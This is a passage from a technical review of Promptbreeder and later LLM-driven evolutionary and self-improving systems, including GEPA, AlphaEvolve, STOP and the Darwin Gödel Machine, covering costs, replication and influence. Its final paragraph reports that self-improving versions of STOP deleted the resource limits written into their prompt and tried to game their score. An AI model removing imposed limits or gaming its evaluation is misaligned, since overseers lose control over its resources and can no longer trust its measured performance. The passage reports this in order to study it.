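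But the argument only shows that Promptbreeder can be better than no optimization. If a cheaper search gives the same accuracy, the user has no reason to pay more, however many questions the prompt is used for, and the test by Wan and colleagues suggests that this is often the case. The user also has to pay for another search if they change models and the old prompt stops working well.

Promptbreeder's critics tend not to mention that exemplars make every later question longer. If they add 300 tokens each time, a million questions will use 300 million extra tokens, about as many as an entire Promptbreeder run. A short evolved instruction such as "SOLUTION" adds almost none. So a Promptbreeder run might be worthwhile for a heavily used service if it finds a short prompt that is nearly as accurate as one with exemplars.

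### How budget rules change the ranking

A ranking of optimizers depends on what the comparison holds fixed. Wan and colleagues capped their main experiment at 32 passes, too few for Promptbreeder to score a starting population of 40 even once. They left it out of that experiment because it needs many more iterations to converge. A tight cap favours methods that improve one good prompt quickly over methods that need more passes to benefit from a large and varied population.

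The comparison also depends on the unit of measurement. On arithmetic tasks, Agarwal and colleagues counted 8,292 calls for ProTeGi (which they call APO) and 2,160 for PromptAgent, which explores possible rewrites as a branching tree. But PromptAgent's calls were much longer, so it used more tokens (1.33 million against 0.78 million) and cost more (USD 2.67 against USD 1.55).

PromptWizard used 25 labelled questions per task, whereas Promptbreeder's training sets had between 198 and 9,741. Where experts have to write the answers by hand, labelling could easily cost more than the model calls. None of these comparisons tested Promptbreeder with 25 questions, and drawing fresh batches of 100, as it normally does, would not protect it from overfitting to so small a set.

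More recent work tries to reduce the cost of optimization. *CAPO* (Zehle, Schlager and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing optimizers need too many model calls and input tokens. Its optimizer is also evolutionary, but it borrows methods from automated machine learning, a field that has long had to choose between candidates that take a lot of computation to test. One of these methods is racing, which stops testing a candidate once it has clearly fallen behind. Promptbreeder, by contrast, tests both units in every tournament on the full 100 questions, even when one is clearly losing.

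*promptolution* (2025), an open-source library of prompt optimizers, lets users set a token limit. Giving every method the same limit is probably the fairest simple way to compare them, since tokens largely determine the cost. Researchers would still need to compare the methods at several limits, because one that is behind after a million tokens may be ahead after a hundred million.

### The state of replication

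Nobody seems to have published a full replication of Promptbreeder's main result. Neither of the two comparisons above includes a Promptbreeder score on GSM8K, the benchmark where evolution helped most in the original experiments, or tests Promptbreeder without hyper-mutation.

Wan and colleagues also scored prompts differently from the original Promptbreeder, which could affect the search. They used a fixed validation set of about 50 questions and counted an evaluation only for each new prompt, whereas the original scores both contestants again, on a fresh batch, in every tournament. A fixed set requires less computation, but a prompt that gets an undeserved high score keeps it permanently. Their run was also much smaller, with 240 evaluations instead of about 1,000. The PromptWizard paper does not specify the population size for its Promptbreeder runs.

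Promptbreeder claims that a varied population, evolving over many generations, keeps improving after simpler methods have stalled. A short run with a small population removes the conditions under which this is supposed to happen, so a weak result from one is not a failed replication. It shows that the reduced version is a poor choice at that budget, but the result at full size could still be correct. Similarly, a good score from a system that borrows only the thinking styles would not confirm that evolving mutation-prompts works.

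The full-size result is harder to check than it should be, partly because Google DeepMind does not appear to have released official code. Programmers have posted unofficial versions online, but working code is only the first step in a replication, and anyone writing it has to resolve the paper's inconsistencies about operators and answer lengths. The original model is another obstacle, since even Wan and colleagues, at Google, used a different version of PaLM 2. The most practical replication would repeat full-size runs on an open model, with and without hyper-mutation, and report how much the results vary between runs.

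### Stronger models

Fernando and colleagues expected larger and more capable models to amplify Promptbreeder's gains. Later evidence comes mostly from other optimizers, and on GSM8K it suggests that stronger models gain less. Agarwal and colleagues report that PromptWizard raised GPT-3.5 from 57.1% to 75.6% but GPT-4 only from 92% to 95.4%. Both models made about 43% fewer errors, but GPT-4 had far fewer to begin with.

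These figures warrant some caution because another table in the same paper lists PromptWizard's GSM8K score with GPT-3.5 Turbo as 90%, not 75.6%.

On the language tasks, by contrast, the choice of optimizer still mattered with a stronger model. With GPT-4, PromptWizard averaged 76.4% on the 19 tasks and Instinct 66.0%, a gap of about 10 points, compared with 6 points on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Many of these tasks have an unstated rule or an unusual answer format, which even a stronger model can't follow unless the prompt explains it.

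Results on Google's later models are also mixed. Wan and colleagues found that, without exemplars, ProTeGi raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on BIG-Bench Hard from 75.1% to 80.4%. With exemplars chosen by the swapping search, it added only two points. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it lowered the score of the older Gemini 1.0 Pro from 69.1% to 68.6%.

Researchers are still developing new optimizers, including one in *Learning from Prompt itself* (2026), which cites Promptbreeder. But GPT-4 and the Gemini models in these tests date from 2023 and 2024, and current models are much stronger. Prompt optimization probably still helps when a prompt has to give the model information about the task that it could not otherwise know. There is much less reason to expect a benefit from searching for a better way to say "think step by step" to a model that already reasons without being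 asked.

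## Influence on evolutionary search with language models

Earlier systems had already used a language model as a mutation operator, and Promptbreeder did not claim to be the first. It added a way to evolve the instructions for making changes along with the candidates. Many later systems use a language model to mutate candidates, but only a few do anything similar with the instructions, and it is hard to show that they got the idea from Promptbreeder.

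### Before Promptbreeder

Most random edits to a computer program break it, which makes programs hard to evolve. In *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), Lehman and colleagues replaced random edits with changes written by a language model trained on code, which are much more likely to produce a working program. They evolved Python programs that each built a simulated walking robot.

Two papers from February 2023 took the idea further. In *Language Model Crossover*, Meyerson and colleagues gave a model a short list of existing candidates and let it continue the list. The next entry tends to mix features of the earlier ones, so the model performs a kind of crossover without being told to. They evolved bit strings, sentences, equations, Python code and prompts for image generators. In *EvoPrompting*, Chen, Dohan and So evolved code that defines neural networks. Despite its name, their method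 searches for network designs, not prompts.

Fernando and colleagues credit all three papers with observing that language models are good at generating mutations from examples. They present mutation-prompts and hyper-mutation as successive additions to the direct variation used in *Language Model Crossover*.

Promptbreeder compares hyper-mutation to population-based training, a 2017 method that adjusts settings such as the learning rate while a group of neural networks trains. Fernando and Osindero co-wrote both papers. Promptbreeder applies a similar idea to instructions written in English.

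### Citation, borrowing and resemblance

If researchers acknowledge that they borrowed an idea from Promptbreeder, that is good evidence that it influenced their system's design. A citation shows little more than that they knew of the paper, and using Promptbreeder as a baseline shows that they thought it worth beating. A similar design alone is ambiguous evidence, because two teams can have the same idea independently or take it from the same earlier work.

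FunSearch, another Google DeepMind system, resembles Promptbreeder only in its general scheme. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) evolved a single function inside a larger program and scored each version of the function by running the program. One problem was to find large cap sets, which are collections of vectors in which no three lie on a line. FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions, larger than any previously known in that dimension.

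Each FunSearch prompt contains two earlier functions, sorted by score, and the first line of a third, which the model completes. Some of Promptbreeder's operators also have the model continue a sorted list, but *Language Model Crossover* had already used lists of examples, and FunSearch does not evolve mutation-prompts. FunSearch appeared less than three months after the Promptbreeder preprint, so the two teams were probably working at the same time.

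AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), FunSearch's successor, evolves whole code files instead of single functions. Its best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method that had stood for 56 years. It also has an option called meta prompt evolution, in which the model writes instructions and context for its own later prompts. These evolve alongside the programs but in a separate database.

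This is close to Promptbreeder's central idea, because in both systems the text that guides the next change also evolves. Novikov and colleagues cite Promptbreeder only in their review of related work, as an example of using evolution to improve prompts, and not where they describe this option. The two papers came from the same company, so the idea may well have passed between teams, but the papers share no authors and the citation doesn't show whether it did.

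AlphaEvolve also provides some of the better evidence that evolving instructions can help. Novikov and colleagues ran each experiment with three random seeds, and results on matrix multiplication got worse when they turned this option off. But they tested this on only one of their two ablation problems. The option also adds new context, so the benefit may come partly from extra information about the problem rather than from better instructions.

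*CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, also has a meta-prompting operator. Its developers tested it on problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, so the operator is at least as likely to have come from AlphaEvolve as from Promptbreeder.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

The Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP, appeared in October 2023, only days after Promptbreeder. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short program, the improver, that asks a language model for better versions of a solution and returns the best one. They then gave the improver its own code as the solution to improve:

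I(t) = I(t−1)( û, I(t−1), L )

I(t) is the improver after round t, and L is the language model. The score û is the average quality of the solutions an improver produces on a set of tasks. Promptbreeder does not score its mutation-prompts directly in this way.

With GPT-4, the average result rose over the first three rounds. An improver evolved on one problem also beat the original on five others, by margins ranging from 1.5 points on an assignment problem to 54 points on 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle. With the weaker GPT-3.5 and Mixtral models, performance fell, so this kind of self-improvement seems to need a model that is already good at writing such programs.

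Zelikman and colleagues cite Promptbreeder mainly to distinguish STOP from it. They argue that APE, OPRO and Promptbreeder use a fixed program to write better prompts, whereas STOP also improves the program. This slightly understates what Promptbreeder does, because it also evolves the mutation-prompts it uses to write new prompts. But the rest of its program, including the tournaments and the choice of operators, stays fixed.

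*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to acknowledging Promptbreeder's influence. It describes a coding agent that edits its own code. At each step, the system picks an agent from an archive. The agent examines the record of its test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the modified agent on programming tasks. Over 80 steps, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

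Zhang and colleagues name Promptbreeder among the research on open-endedness (the search for systems that keep producing novelty) that inspired them to accumulate "diverse stepping stones" in the Darwin Gödel Machine. They also list it among prompt optimizers. This is more than a routine citation, but what they drew on was a broad principle. Promptbreeder isn't a very good example of that principle, because each tournament overwrites the loser. It keeps a record of past champions, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps every agent that still works well enough to edit code, including mediocre ones.

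None of these papers seems to credit Promptbreeder as the source of a specific mechanism in its own system, and none uses Promptbreeder as a baseline in its main comparisons.

### GEPA: learning from written feedback

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, is a prompt optimizer with a very different way of making and choosing mutations. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, designed it for systems that make several model calls, each with its own prompt. (Agrawal is not the Agarwal who worked on PromptWizard.) It works as follows:

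1. The program splits the training examples into a feedback set and a selection set. It starts with one candidate, the system with its original prompts.
2. It picks a candidate, chooses one of that candidate's prompts in rotation, and runs the system on a small batch from the feedback set.
3. It records the model's reasoning and outputs, the scores, and any written feedback from the evaluator, such as an error message or a list of requirements that the answer missed.
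4. A language model receives this record with the current prompt, diagnoses what went wrong and writes a new prompt.
5. The program tests the new prompt on the same batch. If the score improves, the new candidate joins the pool and the program tests it on the whole selection set.
6. When the budget runs out, the program returns the candidate with the highest average score on the selection set.

Promptbreeder's mutations use much less information. Its Lamarckian operator uses a correct working-out, but no operator gives the model a wrong answer and an explanation of the mistake.

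One of GEPA's prompts for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, illustrates the difference. The original prompt only told the model to produce a search query from the question and a summary of the first document. The evolved prompt explains that the query should look for what the first search missed. For example, if the summary covers a small parish but the question asks about the wider region, the model should search for the region. Rewording the original prompt would be unlikely to produce such task-specific advice.

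GEPA also differs in how it picks candidates to mutate. For each example in the selection set, it notes which candidates got the best score. It drops any candidate that another one dominates, meaning that the other does at least as well on every example and better on at least one. It then picks candidate k with probability

p(k) = f(k) / Σ f(j)

where f(k) is the number of examples on which k has the best score, alone or tied, and the sum covers all the remaining candidates.

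Suppose there are three prompts and four questions, with 1 for a right answer:

| Prompt | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |

GEPA drops C because A answers every question C does, plus question 2. It keeps B, the worst prompt on average, because only B answers question 4. It then picks A three-quarters of the time and B the rest. In a Promptbreeder tournament on these questions, B would lose to either of the others, and whatever made it work on question 4 might disappear.

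### GEPA's results

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six benchmarks covering mathematics, document search, instruction-following and privacy. The table gives average scores for the small open model Qwen3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini. MIPROv2 optimizes instructions and exemplars together, and TextGrad rewrites prompts using written criticism. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights.

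| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 45.2 | 53.0 |
| MIPROv2 | 47.8 | 58.7 |
| TextGrad | – | 59.1 |
| GRPO | 48.9 | – |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 65.2 |

GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six benchmarks. GRPO won on AIME-2025, a set of 30 competition problems, by 38% to 32%.

The paper's headline claim is that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO, where a rollout is one scored run of the system on one example. That figure comes from a single benchmark and counts only the 678 rollouts before GEPA reached its best prompt. GEPA's full budgets ranged from 1,839 to 7,051 rollouts and averaged 3,936, about a sixth of GRPO's 24,000. That is still a large reduction, and GEPA's budgets are also small compared with the roughly 100,000 training questions answered in a full Promptbreeder run.

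The study did not include Promptbreeder as a baseline, so it can't show whether GEPA is better. Its main text cites Promptbreeder once, in a list of methods that use language models to optimize prompts. But the results are relevant to both of Promptbreeder's main ideas.

GEPA's results support the emphasis on diversity. On four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, GEPA raised the average score by 12.4 points. A version that always mutated the best candidate gained only 6.1 points, and one that kept the four best gained 5.1. About half of the improvement therefore depended on keeping candidates with different strengths.

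GEPA, however, does not evolve mutation-prompts; its request to diagnose mistakes and write a new prompt stays the same throughout. Better information about failures may matter more than better wording of the request, though nobody seems to have tested the two in the same system. *Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems* (2026), which cites Promptbreeder, EvoPrompt and GEPA, takes GEPA's approach further. Its mutation operator is a coding agent that can look through the search history and run its own tests before committing to a change.

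GEPA also complicates the earlier finding by Wan and colleagues that exemplars matter more than instructions. With both models, its instructions beat MIPROv2's combination of instructions and exemplars, and its prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the change partly to newer models, which are better at following detailed instructions and analysing their own mistakes. If they are right, searching for instructions has become more worthwhile since 2023, at least on tasks with something specific to learn.

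### Where later papers place Promptbreeder

Papers on prompt optimization often group Promptbreeder with EvoPrompt under evolutionary search. Agrawal and colleagues instead group it with APE, OPRO and PromptWizard, and use EvoPrompt as the example of an evolutionary method. Neither classification reflects the feature that Promptbreeder presents as most important.

Two 2026 accounts of self-improving systems omit Promptbreeder, although it was an early attempt to make a language model improve its own method of improvement. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* traces one open-ended line of work through Gödel Agent, the Darwin Gödel Machine and their successors. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* begins with the theoretical Gödel machine and *Evolution through Large Models*, then moves on to the same recent systems. Promptbreeder is probably left out because the later systems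 rewrite code, which can change far more of a system's behaviour than a prompt can.

### A production system at LinkedIn

LinkedIn uses evolutionary prompt search in its customer-support agent. In *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) cite Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt among the work that motivated the design. In their algorithm, a language model writes a starting population of prompts from LinkedIn's business rules. The program keeps the best prompts, combines pairs of them, mutates the results and repeats. If a prompt breaks a business rule, the program gives it a fitness of zero or excludes it.

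The published algorithm does not evolve mutation-prompts. It also stores each prompt's score on a fixed set of examples, whereas Promptbreeder draws new questions for each evaluation. The design is therefore closer to EvoPrompt. It shows that companies find the general scheme useful, but not that they need Promptbreeder's version.

The evidence for the prompt search itself is thin. In a test of deciding whether to search the help pages or pass a customer to a human consultant, the population's average accuracy rose from 62.6% to 68.0% in two generations, and the best prompt's rose from 66.7% to 73.3%. The test had only 30 examples, so the best prompt gained two correct answers. Removing either crossover or mutation eliminated that gain.

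The effects were much larger in a two-week trial with real users. The new system raised routing accuracy by 30.6 points and the rate at which users resolved questions themselves by 9.0 points. However, it replaced the old prompt, article retrieval method and evaluation process all at once, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from evolving prompts.

### The self-improvement claim

In October 2023, The Decoder's news report *Deepmind's Promptbreeder automates prompt engineering* quoted co-author Tim Rocktäschel as calling the system "an important stepping stone" towards open-ended self-improvement, which he described as a "holy grail of AI research". The report also relayed the team's view that self-reference was critical to the results. The ablations offer only limited support for that view, since removing hyper-mutation made little difference on most benchmarks.

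The Promptbreeder paper makes a more limited claim about how far the system can change: "we only adapt the prompt content not the prompting algorithm itself". Promptbreeder can rewrite its two task-prompts, but it can't add a third, check an answer before giving it, or start using a calculator. Its fitness measure and hyper-mutation prompt are also fixed.

Later systems removed some of these limits:

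| System | What it can change | What stays fixed | Where scores come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptbreeder | Task-prompts, mutation-prompts and exemplars | The sequence of model calls; the hyper-mutation prompt | Questions with known answers |
| STOP | The program that makes improvements | The model; the tasks | Quality of solutions to the tasks |
| GEPA | The prompts in a system with several model calls | The sequence of calls; the request for a new prompt | A task metric, with written feedback |
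| AlphaEvolve | Code, and optionally the instructions for changing it | The evaluator | A program supplied by the user |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own code, including its tools and workflow | The archive; the rule for choosing parents | Coding benchmarks |

STOP and the Darwin Gödel Machine are not limited to the fixed prompting structure, because they edit code and can add new steps and tools. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine by making the procedure for self-modification editable too. Its task-solving agent and the agent that modifies it are parts of one program, so it has no fixed top level like Promptbreeder's hyper-mutation prompt.

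The external measure of success has been much harder to remove. Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automated evaluator, which rules out problems that require experiments by hand. AlphaEvolve can use a language model to grade qualities such as simplicity, and LinkedIn's system also relies partly on models as judges. This lets the systems handle more kinds of problems, but people still decide what counts as a good result.

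A good reason to keep the fitness measure fixed is that a system able to rewrite it could raise its score without getting better at the task. Zelikman and colleagues ran into a related problem when they wrote limits on computing resources into the improver's own prompt. Later versions of the improver deleted the limits, and some tried to game the score. The researchers moved the limits into the description of the scoring function, which the improver was not asked to rewrite.
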